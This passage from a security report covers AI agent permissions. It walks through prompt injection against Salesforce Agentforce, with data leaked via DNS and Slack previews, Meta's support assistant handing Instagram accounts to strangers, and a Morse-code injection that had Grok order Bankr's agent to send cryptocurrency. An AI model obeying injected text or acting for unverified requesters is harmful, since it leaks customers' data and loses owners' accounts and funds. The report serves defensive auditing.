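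The researchers had the agent collect company names, deal sizes and email addresses. They could have asked for anything else the tool could reach, which in a typical deployment includes contacts and accounts, according to Zenity's report, quoted in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026). A stranger's enquiry could therefore expose information about unrelated customers.

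Accounts of the attack differ on whose permissions determined what the agent could reach. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, writes that the agent could reach whatever the employee using it could, while 三村 describes the permissions as the agent's own. An auditor needs to find out which applies, because if the agent uses the employee's permissions, the damage depends on who asks about the lead, as with ServiceNow's agents.

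#### Three faults

Trusted URLs, the filter that should have blocked the image in the agent's answer, mishandled some domain endings and special character sequences, so a crafted address got through. Poireault reports that the data left through DNS, the system that finds the network address for a domain name. Each lookup contains the domain name, so data placed in the name reaches whoever runs the domain's DNS server.

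According to Antipov, Agentforce could then tell the employee that it had blocked the content, even though the data had already gone. A company that sees such a message should check its network logs before assuming the attack failed.

The second fault involved links that Agentforce posted in Slack. Slack fetches a page as soon as someone posts a link to it, to show a preview. If the agent put data into a link to the attacker's server, Slack's request delivered that data to the attacker.

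The third fault let an outsider send phishing messages to an employee's colleagues under the name of an agent they trusted. Agentforce had an action that could reply to Slack threads without asking the employee or clearly showing who had prompted the message. The action came in a standard set named Slack Knowledge. A company that added the set only so that its agent could look things up didn't need the posting action, and removing it would have stopped the phishing.

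#### What Salesforce fixed

Zenity reported the faults on 1 June 2026. On 19 August it confirmed that the address filter had been repaired, though Poireault dates the repair to 18 August. By 20 August Slack messages showed who had prompted them, and by 21 September the agent had to ask for confirmation before posting. 三村 found no public evidence that anyone had exploited SalesBleed.

The planted lead remains in the database after an attack. Antipov points out that every new question about it gives the instructions another chance to work, so a company should look for suspicious leads and remove them even if the first attempt failed.

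The fix for ForcedLeak didn't prevent SalesBleed because the agent still read text submitted by strangers and could still access other records. Trusted URLs had to detect every form of dangerous address, so an attacker could get through by finding one it missed. Limiting what the agent can read doesn't depend on detecting an attack. If an agent could read only the lead it was processing, a successful injection would send the attacker only the information they had submitted.

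That limit suits an agent that summarises new leads, but not a general assistant that has to answer questions about any customer. A company could use a separate agent for each job and keep text from the public form away from the agent that can read accounts.

#### Changing records instead of copying them

Zenity has also demonstrated an attack that uses write access, on Salesforce Einstein, another Salesforce AI product. Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury planted customer records containing instructions and relied on a salesperson to ask a routine question about recent cases. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes the result as rerouting customer contacts through an attacker's domain. Einstein can update contact details, so a company could have prevented this attack, unlike ForcedLeak, by withholding that permission.

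### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Salesloft sells software for sales teams, including Drift, an AI chat agent. Companies that connected Drift to Salesforce gave it OAuth tokens, and in August 2025 attackers used stolen tokens to copy those companies' records. The main account is Google's advisory, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Google sells security services through Mandiant, which Salesloft hired to help investigate.

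Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The number that lost data may be lower. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* also puts the number affected in the hundreds.

#### What the attackers did

The attackers were active in Salesforce from at least 8 to 18 August. In one sequence that Google published, they first counted a company's accounts, deals, users and support cases. They then requested users' names, email addresses and phone numbers, and up to 10,000 cases in a single query. A program with a token can send such queries directly, at a speed that a salesperson prompting an agent in a conversation would struggle to match.

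Google believes that the attackers mainly wanted credentials. After copying the data, they searched it for passwords, Amazon cloud keys, and access tokens for Snowflake, a service that stores company data. Customers and staff sometimes paste such secrets into support cases. These might let an attacker change or delete data in another system, even if the stolen Drift token could only read data. An auditor assessing what a token can reach should therefore include any credentials in the records it can open.

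The advisory doesn't explain how the attackers obtained the tokens or list the tokens' scopes. It does report that the attackers deleted their query jobs, the entries that Salesforce keeps for large requests. This doesn't establish that they could alter customer records, and Google doesn't report that they did. It also isn't obvious why a sales chat agent would need access to thousands of support cases. If Drift could work without them, that access was excess privilege, although it was permission to read rather than write.

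#### Cutting off access

Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August, according to the security vendor Field Effect. The next day, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Salesforce later disabled its other integrations with Salesloft's products. Google found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform, which had accepted valid tokens as designed.

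On 28 August Google reported that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked the tokens and advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

Revoking Drift's tokens didn't cancel the passwords and keys in the records the attackers had copied, so each company had to search its own data for them and replace them. The attackers deleted their query jobs, but this didn't erase Salesforce's logs, so companies could still investigate what the attackers had requested.

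### Later thefts from other vendors

In June 2026, attackers stole tokens from Klue, a vendor whose market-intelligence platform connects to customers' sales systems. They entered Klue's servers with an old credential that the company had created for an abandoned prototype, according to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026). They then added code that collected customers' tokens for Salesforce, HubSpot, Slack and other services, and used the tokens to copy data.

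One victim was Huntress, a security vendor, and much of that report is based on its published account. Huntress lost business contacts, price quotes and other sales data, but no passwords or payment card details. Three days after Klue's general alert, Huntress staff received emails giving them 48 hours to make contact. Huntress could not control the forgotten credential at Klue, only what its own token for Klue allowed.

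The April 2026 breach of Vercel through Context.ai also relied on a token that a customer had granted to an AI product. Microsoft (2026) describes a series of campaigns between mid-2025 and mid-2026 that abused such trusted connections to reach Salesforce data.

### Which defences work against both routes

A company that protects its agent against injection may leave the stolen-token route untouched:

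| Measure | Agent steered through a lead | Token stolen from a vendor |
|---|---|---|
| A model that resists injection better | Fewer attacks succeed | No effect |
| Filtering web addresses in answers | Blocks leaks through images and links, unless the filter has a gap | No effect |
| Approval before the agent sends email | Blocks leaks by email if the employee refuses | No effect |
| Removing permission to change records | Data can still leak | Data can still leak |
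| Allowing access to fewer records | Less data can leak | Less data can leak |

The first three measures have no effect on a thief because no model takes part in the theft.

Removing permission to change records is still worthwhile, since it would prevent tampering like that in the Einstein demonstration. But ForcedLeak, the data leaks in SalesBleed and the reported Drift thefts all consisted of reading and copying data, so a company that made every integration read-only and did nothing else would still have been exposed to them.

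Narrower read access helps in both cases, as long as the company limits the account or token and not only the agent's tool. Each integration also needs its own limit, because restricting Agentforce does not affect a token that Drift holds.

A stolen token is easier to block than a steered agent because the thief usually connects from a new network address. Of the 20 addresses that Larsen and colleagues list for the Drift attackers, 18 were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. A company that accepts a vendor's token only from the vendor's own addresses would block those connections. A steered agent sends its queries from its usual address under its usual account, so the company would have to notice that an agent working on one new lead had started reading other people's records.

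## Meta's support assistant and the hijacked Instagram accounts

In spring 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to link their own email addresses to other people's accounts, then using those addresses to reset the passwords. They did not steal a token or plant instructions in a record. The details come mainly from journalists and from Meta, which has an interest in who is blamed.

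### What the assistant was for

Meta tested the assistant on Facebook in December 2025 and began a worldwide rollout on 19 March 2026. Meta (2026) promised that the assistant would resolve account problems "from start to finish" and listed password resets among its tasks. Meta had also begun offering it to people who couldn't log in, starting with some cases in the US and Canada.

Meta had good reasons to automate this work. State attorneys general had complained to the company about a dramatic increase in hijacked accounts and locked-out users (National Association of Attorneys General, *Meta Account Takeovers and Lockouts*, 2024). Meta credits its AI agents with a 30% rise in the number of US and Canadian users who recovered hacked accounts in 2025 (Isaac and Tan, *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, 2026).

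### How the attackers took over an account

The method spread through a video on Telegram, a messaging service. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta's own AI chatbot* and Krebs on Security (2026) describe these steps:

1. The attacker connects through a VPN, a service that hides a user's real location, and appears to be near the target's home town.
2. The attacker starts a password reset for the target's account and chooses to chat with the assistant.
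3. The attacker asks the assistant to link a new email address to the account.
4. The assistant sends a code to the new address, and the attacker types the code into the chat.
5. The assistant displays a "Reset Password" button, and the attacker sets a new password.

The news site TechCrunch confirmed that the mailbox in the video had received the code.

The code in the fourth step proved only that the attacker could read their own email. To test ownership, Meta would have had to send the code to an address or phone number already on the account. The only evidence linking the attacker to the owner was the attacker's apparent location, which was weak evidence because anyone can choose a location with a VPN. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) had told users that the company's systems recognised familiar devices and locations "better than ever".

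Meta explained the fault in letters to state officials. The Nebraska copy, *Incident Notification* (2026), says that the support tool worked as intended but that a "separate code path" had a bug. The system failed to check that the email address in the request matched the one on the account, so it sent password reset links to addresses unconnected to the account.

In the video, the assistant adds an email address to the account. In Meta's letter, the system sends a reset link to an address that the requester supplies, which it could do without saving that address anywhere. Either action gives an attacker control of the account, but an auditor who looked only for permission to edit the email field might miss a tool that sends reset links to any address.

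### The victims

The listing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) reports 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. It dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, just over six weeks later. Abuse may have begun earlier, because Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March, according to a 404 Media report cited in Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026).

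Meta counted users whose passwords were reset through the tool, who did not use two-factor authentication (a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone) and whose accounts an intruder had probably entered. It calls the figure an upper bound because some of those users may have reset their own passwords. Isaac and Tan, who saw internal Meta documents, report a larger figure of about 34,000 affected accounts and say attackers breached 20,000 of them. They don't explain the other 14,000, which may include accounts where the attacker reset the password but couldn't pass the second login step.

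The attackers changed the usernames of more than 3,500 accounts. Short usernames sell for high prices, and the Telegram account that posted the video put the combined resale value of some stolen names at more than half a million dollars, according to Krebs on Security. Other attackers wanted an audience and posted pro-Iranian messages from the account of John Bentivegna, Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Reported victims also include the beauty retailer Sephora, the home security company SimpliSafe and the security researcher Jane Manchun Wong.

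The best-known account on most lists of hijacked accounts is the Obama White House's, dormant since 2017. Meta confirmed the hack but disputed that it involved this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

An intruder could read a victim's private messages, date of birth and contact details, and reach connected accounts and linked services. Meta says it doesn't know what, if anything, the intruders looked at. Some victims couldn't get help from a person afterwards. CPO Magazine quotes one who spent six hours trying and received four broken links from the support AI.

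### When Meta closed the hole

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said on Monday 1 June that the company had resolved the issue. On Tuesday, more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reports one channel's claim that Meta had removed only the "Get Support" button and that scripts could still reach the system behind it.

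Meta's letter of 5 June contradicts this. The company writes that on the day it discovered the attacks, it disabled the tool, took the vulnerable code out of service and cancelled the reset links the code had generated. It then made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity before logging in again. The letter also shows that Stone's "resolved" meant only that the tool was off, since Meta was still promising to fix the faulty check before relaunching it.

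The evidence doesn't settle which side was right. People selling stolen usernames had a reason to claim that their method still worked, and some owners may not have noticed until Tuesday that their accounts were stolen on Sunday. Wong's report is harder to explain, because Wong lost a second account after the announcement even though it had two-factor authentication, which the attackers said defeated their method. Meta's total doesn't show whether this happened to others, because the company counted only accounts without two-factor authentication.

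Isaac and Tan quote an internal decision to pause a single experiment, "IG Forgot Password Chat". Meta left its other AI support products running. It also began reviewing similar recovery systems across its platforms and scheduled its notices to affected users for 19 June.

### The right action on the wrong account

Tenable's travel agent could write to a price field that it had no need to change. Meta's assistant did need to change contact information, including email addresses, and reset passwords. People who have lost access to an account often need this help, and Meta advertises both tasks as part of the assistant's job. But the assistant didn't need the ability to make these changes for someone who didn't own the account.

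A company can limit which kinds of action an agent takes, and it can limit whose records those actions affect. Neither limit replaces the other:

| Request to a support assistant | Does a limit on actions stop it? | Does a limit on records stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| An owner changes the email address on their own account | No | No |
| A stranger changes the email address on that account | No | Yes |
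| An owner gives their own account a verified badge | Yes, if badges aren't on the list of actions | No |

Most permission lists cover only the first kind of limit. An auditor who listed "reset password" as a permission of Meta's assistant would find that it was granted, used and needed, and would not examine it further.

An auditor can see the excess authority by counting each permission as a combination of an action, an account and the person asking. Suppose a service has 1,000 accounts, each with a different owner. An assistant that resets passwords only for account owners needs 1,000 combinations of person and account. If it will reset any account's password for any of those people, it has 1,000 × 1,000, or one million, so 99.9% of its authority is excess. That share grows with the number of accounts. The auditor can't see this in a usage log unless the log records who asked and how the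 system established that they owned the account.

### Whether this was prompt injection

The attacker was the user and asked for something the operator had built the assistant to do, whereas prompt injection overrides the operator's or user's instructions. Willison (2026) concludes that the attack "hardly even qualifies" as prompt injection, and blames Meta for letting a support bot skip through the whole recovery process.

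404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* describes a video in which the attacker briefly and politely asks the assistant to link a new address, names the account and offers to send the code. The request contains no hidden instructions or elaborate story. The attacker used a false location to deceive Instagram's automatic protections, not the model. Meta's explanation doesn't involve any manipulation of the model either.

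Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, compares the attack to social engineering, in which a criminal talks a human support worker into giving them access. He told Krebs on Security that chatbots are just as vulnerable to persuasion. The comparison fairly describes the result, but this attacker hardly had to persuade Meta's assistant.

A filter for malicious text could not have distinguished the attacker from a genuine owner who had lost access to an old mailbox, because both would send the same message, with the same username and a new address. As with BodySnatcher, a model that resists injection better would not have helped. A company that tested the assistant only with known injection attacks could have concluded that it was safe.

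Software that monitors behaviour can use more signals. When Meta launched the assistant, it also described an AI system that had stopped a takeover by detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Attackers can hide the new location by using a VPN server near the victim's home, and the other two signals appear only after they have entered the account.

Stone told The New York Times that back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent was not to blame. This is right in the sense that replacing the model would not have fixed the flaw. But Meta made the assistant a confused deputy by choosing to connect it to a recovery system that lacked a working check, so the company can't treat the agent's authority as separate from the failed checks.

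### Checking ownership outside the model

The safer version of the travel agent took the customer's identity from the login system. A person who can't log in has to prove it another way, and the process might work like this:

1. The person names the account. The recovery software looks up the email address and phone number already on it and sends a code to one of them.
2. The person enters the code in a form, and the software checks it without involving the model.
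3. The software issues a temporary pass that is valid for that account only.
4. The model can now call a tool to change the email address. It supplies the new address and nothing else, because the tool takes the account from the pass.
5. The tool makes the change and notifies the old address.

This design would have stopped the Instagram attackers at the first step. The code would have gone to the owner, alerting them that someone was trying to get in. The tool would have rejected any change the model requested without a pass.

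The check belongs in the tool that makes the change. Meta intended to compare the addresses, but one route to a password reset lacked a working comparison. If every route goes through one tool that requires the check to pass, a developer who adds a new chat window can't leave the check out by accident. The check also applies whether an attacker uses the "Get Support" button or a script.

Owners who have lost both their old mailbox and their phone number need help the most. Meta plans to compare email addresses before any reset, which will stop strangers but also turn these owners away. They need another way to prove their identity, based on stronger evidence than location. Meta already offered an optional selfie video as further proof. A company could also wait a few days before completing a reset and warn the owner at every known address in the meantime. This would delay some honest users,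 but an attacker could no longer take over an account in a single conversation.

Two-factor authentication seems to have protected many owners because it is a check of this kind. The login system required something the attacker didn't have, regardless of what the assistant had already approved.

### Contact details as login credentials

Companies tend to treat an email address as ordinary profile information. Meta's product page for the assistant lists password resets under "Account security and recovery" but changes to contact information under "Privacy and settings", next to notification preferences. This marketing page may not reflect how Meta protects the email field internally, but a permission reviewer could easily make the mistake of grouping the two actions this way.

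On any service that resets passwords by email, whoever controls the address on file can get a new password. Anyone with permission to change the address can therefore also change the password, with one extra step. Changing the address can do more harm than changing only the password, because the reset link the owner would use to get back in goes to the attacker instead.

The same applies to phone numbers that receive login codes, backup email addresses and the answers to security questions. An auditor should mark all of these as high-risk fields. If an integration can change them, the auditor should count every account it could take over that way as within its reach. A company should also require fresh proof of identity before any of these fields is changed, even from someone already logged in, as many services do for a new password.

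Whether an email address needs this protection depends on how other systems use it. An address on a sales lead may only be used to send brochures. But if a customer portal sends password resets to the address in that same column, an agent with permission to correct contact details can give someone else access to a customer's account by changing the address.

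## The Grok wallet

On 4 May 2026 a thief took about 3 billion units of a cryptocurrency called DRB from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The thief got Grok to post a payment instruction in public, and an AI agent run by another company, Bankr, carried it out. Most accounts of the theft come from cryptocurrency news sites, posts on X, and Bankr, which has an interest in how people see its role.

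### Grok, Bankr and the wallet

A blockchain is a public ledger that records who holds which cryptocurrency, and DRB is on one called Base. A wallet is an account on the ledger. The network accepts any transfer signed with the wallet's private key, and no bank can reverse it afterwards. Anyone who knows a wallet's address can send things to it, whether or not the owner wants them.

Grok answers people on X who tag its account, but it can't sign transactions. Bankr's agent signs them for X users who tag it and ask in ordinary language to buy a token or send money to someone. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the agent, which is how Grok got one. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr's rule that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet" and reports that nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet.

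The money in Grok's wallet came from trading fees. In March 2025 a user asked Grok to name a new token. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and Bankr created it. A share of every DRB trade then went to Grok's wallet, according to ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok*. Other users had Grok name 16 more tokens. By 13 March the wallet had collected over half a million dollars in fees, according to The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025).

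### From Morse code to a payment

CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* and BeInCrypto together give this sequence:

1. Grok's wallet holds a membership token for Bankr Club, Bankr's paid tier. The token works like a membership card and widens what the wallet can do.
2. The thief posts a message on X that contains an instruction in Morse code.
3. Grok replies in public with a plain English version. The reply tags Bankr's agent and tells it to send 3 billion DRB to the thief's address.
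4. Bankr's agent treats the reply as an order and sends the tokens.
5. The thief moves the tokens to a second wallet, sells them and deletes the X account.

The thief also deleted the original message, and CryptoSlate could not review it. BitcoinWorld's *SlowMist Reports $174K AI Agent Exploit on Base Chain* says that the security company SlowMist also describes the use of Morse code.

BeInCrypto estimated that the stolen DRB was worth $150,000, SlowMist $174,570, and Cryptoast's *Plus de 200 000 dollars volés à une IA* about $210,000. The thief may have received less, because few people trade DRB and its price fell after the theft.

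Bankr's founder, who goes by Deployer, said that the thief had returned 80% of the money. SlowMist gives a range of 80–88%, while MEXC's *X user tricks Grok and Bankrbot into sending $200K using Morse code* (2026) reports that everything came back. Bankr would have wanted to announce a full recovery if there had been one, so 80% is the safer figure. The money came back in two other cryptocurrencies, so the percentage also depends on the price used for DRB.

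Some reports call the missing part an informal bug bounty (a reward for finding a flaw), but the DRB Task Force calls the whole episode theft. The group told BeInCrypto that the thief offered to return 80% only after the DRB community had obtained the thief's personal details.

### What the membership token did

BeInCrypto and MEXC write that the thief sent the membership token to Grok's wallet. CryptoSlate writes that the thief identified it there before the attack. Both can be true if the thief sent it earlier. The public ledger could settle this, but John's *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok's Wallet* cites the ledger entry for the DRB transfer and none for the gift. Grok's account posted that the attack came after the token arrived, but this is weak evidence because the language model may have repeated what people on X were already writing. The news reports quote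 no statement from xAI.

Accounts also differ on what the token unlocked:

- BeInCrypto writes that it activated the agent's full ability to make transfers.
- Rivera Campos (2026), in *How Grok got prompt-injected*, writes that it let the wallet bypass standard transfer limits. Rivera Campos works for Giskard, which sells security testing for AI.
- HivemindOS's *Bankr Documentation*, a copy of Bankr's manual from June 2026, describes an agent that ignores posts on X from accounts outside the Club, although users without a membership can make transfers through Bankr's website. Under that rule, membership decides whether a post on X can move money at all.

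The same manual complicates all three versions, because it describes the original Club tokens as collectibles that don't grant membership. If that was already true on 4 May, the gift didn't unlock any permissions. Bankr more likely changed the rule later, since SlowMist also found that activating a membership had granted high-risk permissions. Cryptoast cites Vadim, an AI-agent specialist, who believes that Bankr's agent checked for the token before it signed.

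### Permissions that an outsider can enlarge

Whoever sent the membership token, outsiders had expanded this wallet's permissions before. In March 2025, Bankr let an account create a cryptocurrency only if its wallet held 5 million Bankr tokens, worth about $1,600 according to BlockTempo (2025). Grok's wallet held too few, and The Block reports that someone from Bankr's community sent the rest and that Bankr then created DRB on Grok's suggestion.

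In both cases the permission depended on what the wallet held, and anyone could add to its contents without approval from the people responsible for it. A reviewer who checked the wallet's permissions the day before the gift would have recorded fewer than the thief later used.

Companies rarely tie permissions to gifts, but they often tie them to something that people change for unrelated reasons. Suppose an AI bookkeeping assistant can draft payments on the vendor's standard plan and send them on the premium plan. An office manager upgrades to get more storage. The assistant can now send money, although nobody in finance approved it and nobody edited its permissions. The same thing can happen in other ways:

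| The permission depends on | Who can change that | How the assistant gains power |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription tier | Whoever manages the bill | An upgrade includes payments |
| Group membership | The group's owner | Someone adds the assistant's account to a group that can approve invoices |
| Feature flag (a switch that turns a function on for chosen customers) | The vendor | The vendor turns on refunds for everyone |

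Each time the set of granted permissions, G, grows, the review that approved the old set goes out of date. An auditor should find out what each permission depends on and who can change it. If that person couldn't approve a payment permission directly, the company should either count the permission as already granted or require a separate approval before it takes effect, so that an upgrade could make payments available without switching them on for the assistant.

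The newer Club rules stop a gift from granting membership, but customers can subscribe through the agent. On its help page, Bankr tells them to ask the agent in chat, and the agent takes them through the payment. Someone who can steer a customer's messages might be able to buy the upgrade with the customer's money. This probably wouldn't work on X, where the agent ignores non-members.

### A chatbot's post as a payment order

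Bankr's agent correctly attributed the order to Grok's account. A post from an account run by a person is reasonable evidence that the person wants the payment. But Grok replies to strangers, who can largely determine what its replies contain, so a post from Grok shows only that somebody asked for it. Under Bankr's rule about who controls a wallet, anyone on X could therefore have some control over Grok's.

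Grok may have only translated a message, which is ordinary work for a chatbot. Bankr's agent, another confused deputy, then treated the translation as an instruction from Grok itself, as if a bank had paid a stranger because a customer read the stranger's letter aloud at the counter.

SlowMist blames the theft on this direct step from Grok's text to a transfer, without enough checking of identity or intent. Bankr instead stresses that a prompt injection got Grok to issue the instruction, and that Bankr holds no keys to the wallet. SlowMist calls the wallet custodial, meaning a company holds the keys for the user. According to the manual, an outside service called Privy signs payments for such wallets, so Bankr may be right about the keys. The thief didn't need them, because Bankr's agent could get a transfer signed without asking anyone.

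An auditor looking at Grok alone would have found that it could post on X but not make payments. To find the danger, the auditor would have had to check which other systems acted on Grok's posts. A company can create the same chain by accident. Suppose one assistant summarises suppliers' emails in a staff channel, and a second agent pays invoices when someone requests it there. A supplier could write an email that makes the first assistant's summary look like a payment request. The second agent should instead pay invoices when a named employee has approved them in the accounting system.

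Vadim argues that the solution is systems that don't accept a model's text as permission to move money, rather than a smarter model. This view gained support in August 2026, when researchers used encrypted instructions to make Grok hand over users' chats and other personal data. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reports that the attack still worked, although xAI had known about it since June.

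#### The safeguard that Bankr lost

Bankr had seen this happen before. On 7 March 2025 Deployer posted that someone had tricked Grok into sending away its trading fees, according to BlockTempo. Bankr then stopped its agent from responding to Grok, and Deployer told The Block that Grok "was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet".

After the 2026 theft, Deployer said that this block existed only in an earlier version of the agent and that Bankr had not carried it over in a rewrite. The Block's report confirms that Bankr announced the block at the time, but Deployer is the only source for how it disappeared. Bankr could have caught the omission by testing whether the new agent still refused an order from Grok.

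CryptoSlate reports that Bankr has added a stronger block on Grok's account. That protects one wallet, but any other chatbot that answers strangers on X could have the same weakness. Wallet owners can also turn off payments triggered by replies on X, but someone has to know that the wallet exists and change the setting, and Grok's wallet had no administrator.

Bankr also pointed owners to restrictions on API keys. In April 2026, before the theft, it offered keys that could read balances but not make transfers. These wouldn't have prevented the theft, because the order came through X, not from a program using a key.

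### What would have limited the loss

The control has to apply to the wallet, however an order arrives. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* describes several such controls as of August 2026. By default, a wallet can spend no more than $500 in one transaction or in any 24 hours. Owners can also restrict transfers to a list of approved recipients, with a waiting period, but this is off by default.

A $500 limit can't have been in force for Grok's wallet on 4 May, or the transfer would have failed. Either Bankr introduced the limits later, they didn't cover this wallet, or someone had raised or removed them. If Rivera Campos is right about the membership token, the wallet had a limit until the gift of that token lifted it.

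Taking SlowMist's value of $174,570, each control would have had this effect:

| Control | The transfer on 4 May | What the thief could still do |
|---|---|---|
| $500 daily limit | Rejected | Take $500 a day, needing almost a year for the full amount |
| Approved recipients only | Rejected | Try to get an address added to the list, or waste the money through bad trades |
| Approval by a second person | Held until someone decides | Hope that the person approves without reading |

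The daily limit works even if nobody recognises an attack, and it gives the owner time to notice one. But it depends on converting DRB into dollars, and if the price used for this rarely traded token is too low, the limit will allow too much to be transferred. A company that pays invoices in ordinary currency doesn't have this problem, but it must set the limit above its largest routine payment. The list of recipients prevents a thief from using that higher limit to pay an unknown account.

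Neither control works if an attacker can loosen it as easily as someone could expand Grok's permissions. Circle, which also provides wallets for agents, emails a one-time code to confirm any change to a spending limit. An attacker who can only influence what the agent writes doesn't have that code, unless the agent can read the mailbox that receives it.

As with BodySnatcher, a second approval has to come from outside the conversation, because otherwise the thief could try to get Grok to give it. Anchorage Digital, which holds cryptocurrency for institutions, requires a quorum to approve transfers to outside parties and tells customers never to let an agent give that approval. Grok's wallet had no one who could approve a transfer. The safe default for such a wallet is to refuse any payment that needs approval until someone takes responsibility for the account.

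## How to audit an AI integration's permissions

Bankr created Grok's wallet automatically and nobody at xAI administered it, so a review of the systems xAI knew about would probably have missed it. An audit therefore has to begin by finding out which integrations exist. The whole procedure has eight steps:

1. List every integration, with its owner and its credentials.
2. Record what each credential allows in the target system itself (G).
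3. Extract from the logs what the integration used (U).
4. Decide what its work needs (N) and compare the three sets.
5. Calculate reach.
6. Rank the findings.
7. Test the permissions with the integration's own credential.
8. Repeat on a schedule and after every change.

Many companies would get stuck at the third step. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, in which 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access their data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The respondents were judging their own organisations, so the true share may be lower.

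Suppose a bicycle shop has an AI support agent that answers questions about orders, notes when customers want a call back, and refunds returned goods. Its two credentials are an account in the shop's Postgres database and a key for the payment service.

### Integrations, owners and credentials

The inventory should have one row per credential, since an agent may have several and two agents may share one. Sharing hides unused permissions, because the logs record both agents' activity under a single account, and a permission that only one agent uses looks necessary for both. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for payment cards, says in its *AI Principles* guidance that each AI system should have its own credentials, which the company can easily track and revoke.

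Companies that use Microsoft Entra, a service for managing accounts and sign-ins, can start with its list of agent identities, which shows each agent's owners, permissions and sign-in logs. But *Understanding and Preventing Entra ID Agent Identity Attacks*, by the identity security vendor Semperis, explains that older Copilot Studio agents appear in Entra as ordinary program accounts. An auditor who searches only for agent identities will miss them.

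Okta, which sells a competing service, looks for AI agents that employees have connected through OAuth. *Assess AI agents that have privileged OAuth scopes* describes how Okta flags grants with risky scopes. The service relies on a plugin in browsers that the employer manages, so it misses grants that employees make on home computers. It also records who was signed in to the browser at the time, who may not be the person who made the grant.

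Database passwords and payment keys often bypass such services, so the auditor should also get a full list of accounts, keys and connected apps from each system that holds the records. Any entry that nobody can match to a person or a program needs an explanation.

Each integration also needs an owner who can explain its job. Raghu Nandakumara of the security vendor Illumio told Zorz that the business leader who approved an agent should answer for what it does, while the security chief sets the limits on its access. Microsoft Entra similarly separates technical owners from sponsors, who are accountable for the agent's purpose, and requires at least one sponsor per agent. If a sponsor leaves the company, Entra passes the role to their manager, who may never have heard of the agent. An auditor should ask the named person to describe the agent's work, because N depends on the answer.

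### What each credential allows

The auditor should read G from the target system, since the design document, the list of tools and the vendor's documentation can be wrong. Microsoft's documentation rules out privileged administrator roles for agent users, a type of Entra account that lets an agent have a mailbox or join a Teams channel. Semperis tried to assign such roles and succeeded with 3 of the 32 that Entra marks as privileged. It also assigned powerful roles that Entra doesn't mark as privileged, such as Exchange Administrator.

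Entra can also understate G. Companies create agents there from a blueprint, a template whose permissions the agents can inherit. Semperis found that the stable version of Microsoft's programming interface left out the inherited permissions, while the beta version showed them. An audit tool that doesn't check for inheritance may list only a few permissions for an agent that inherits many from its blueprint.

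Postgres has built-in views that list who may do what to each table and column. An account can also get permissions through membership in another role or a grant to everyone, so the rows with the account's name can miss some of its permissions. The function has_table_privilege checks whether an account can perform a given operation on a table, including through these indirect grants. Neither method covers stored functions that run with their owner's permissions. If the agent may call one of these, it can change tables on which it has no grant.

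In Salesforce, the auditor has to combine the profile and every permission set assigned to the agent's account, because the account gets all the permissions they grant. The combined field permissions show which fields the account may read or edit. However, custom code can run in a mode that ignores field permissions, so an agent with a tool that calls such code may be able to change a field that its account can't edit.

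At the bicycle shop, the database account can read, insert, update and delete rows in all 12 tables, which makes 48 permissions. The payment key allows 6 write operations: issuing refunds, sending payouts, creating invoices, creating payment links, creating discount codes and cancelling service plans. So G contains 54 permissions.

### What the logs show

The audit needs a period of observation, and the available instruments differ in how far back they go:

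| Instrument | Use it covers |
|---|---|
| AWS, last accessed information | At least 400 days for services |
| AWS, unused access analyzer | 1 to 365 days, as the company chooses |
| AWS Security Hub | 90 days, fixed |
| Google Cloud, role recommendations | At most 90 days |
| Microsoft, app governance | 90 days |
| Okta, risky grants to AI agents | None, since it judges scopes and not use |
| Postgres and Salesforce permission lists | None, since they show only what is granted |

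The AWS figures, including the one for Security Hub, come from AWS, and the second row's figure is in its *Create an IAM Access Analyzer unused access analyzer*. AWS's record is shorter than 400 days in some newer regions. Google Cloud's 90-day maximum comes from its *Overview of role recommendations*. A company can start receiving recommendations after 30 or 60 days, but Google Cloud warns that they may be less accurate. The Microsoft period comes from Microsoft's *View your app details with app governance*.

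The AWS analyzer checks only permissions that have existed for the whole period it is set to cover, so a 365-day setting misses any unused permission granted within the past year. A company could use a 90-day setting to find permissions that appear unused, then check each one against the 400-day record before concluding that nobody needs it.

Each instrument also has gaps in what it counts as use:

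- AWS records attempts, including those it refused, so a permission can look used when every request failed. It gives details of individual actions only for management operations, such as creating or deleting a storage area. An agent that overwrites customer files all day does so through data operations, which don't appear in that detail.
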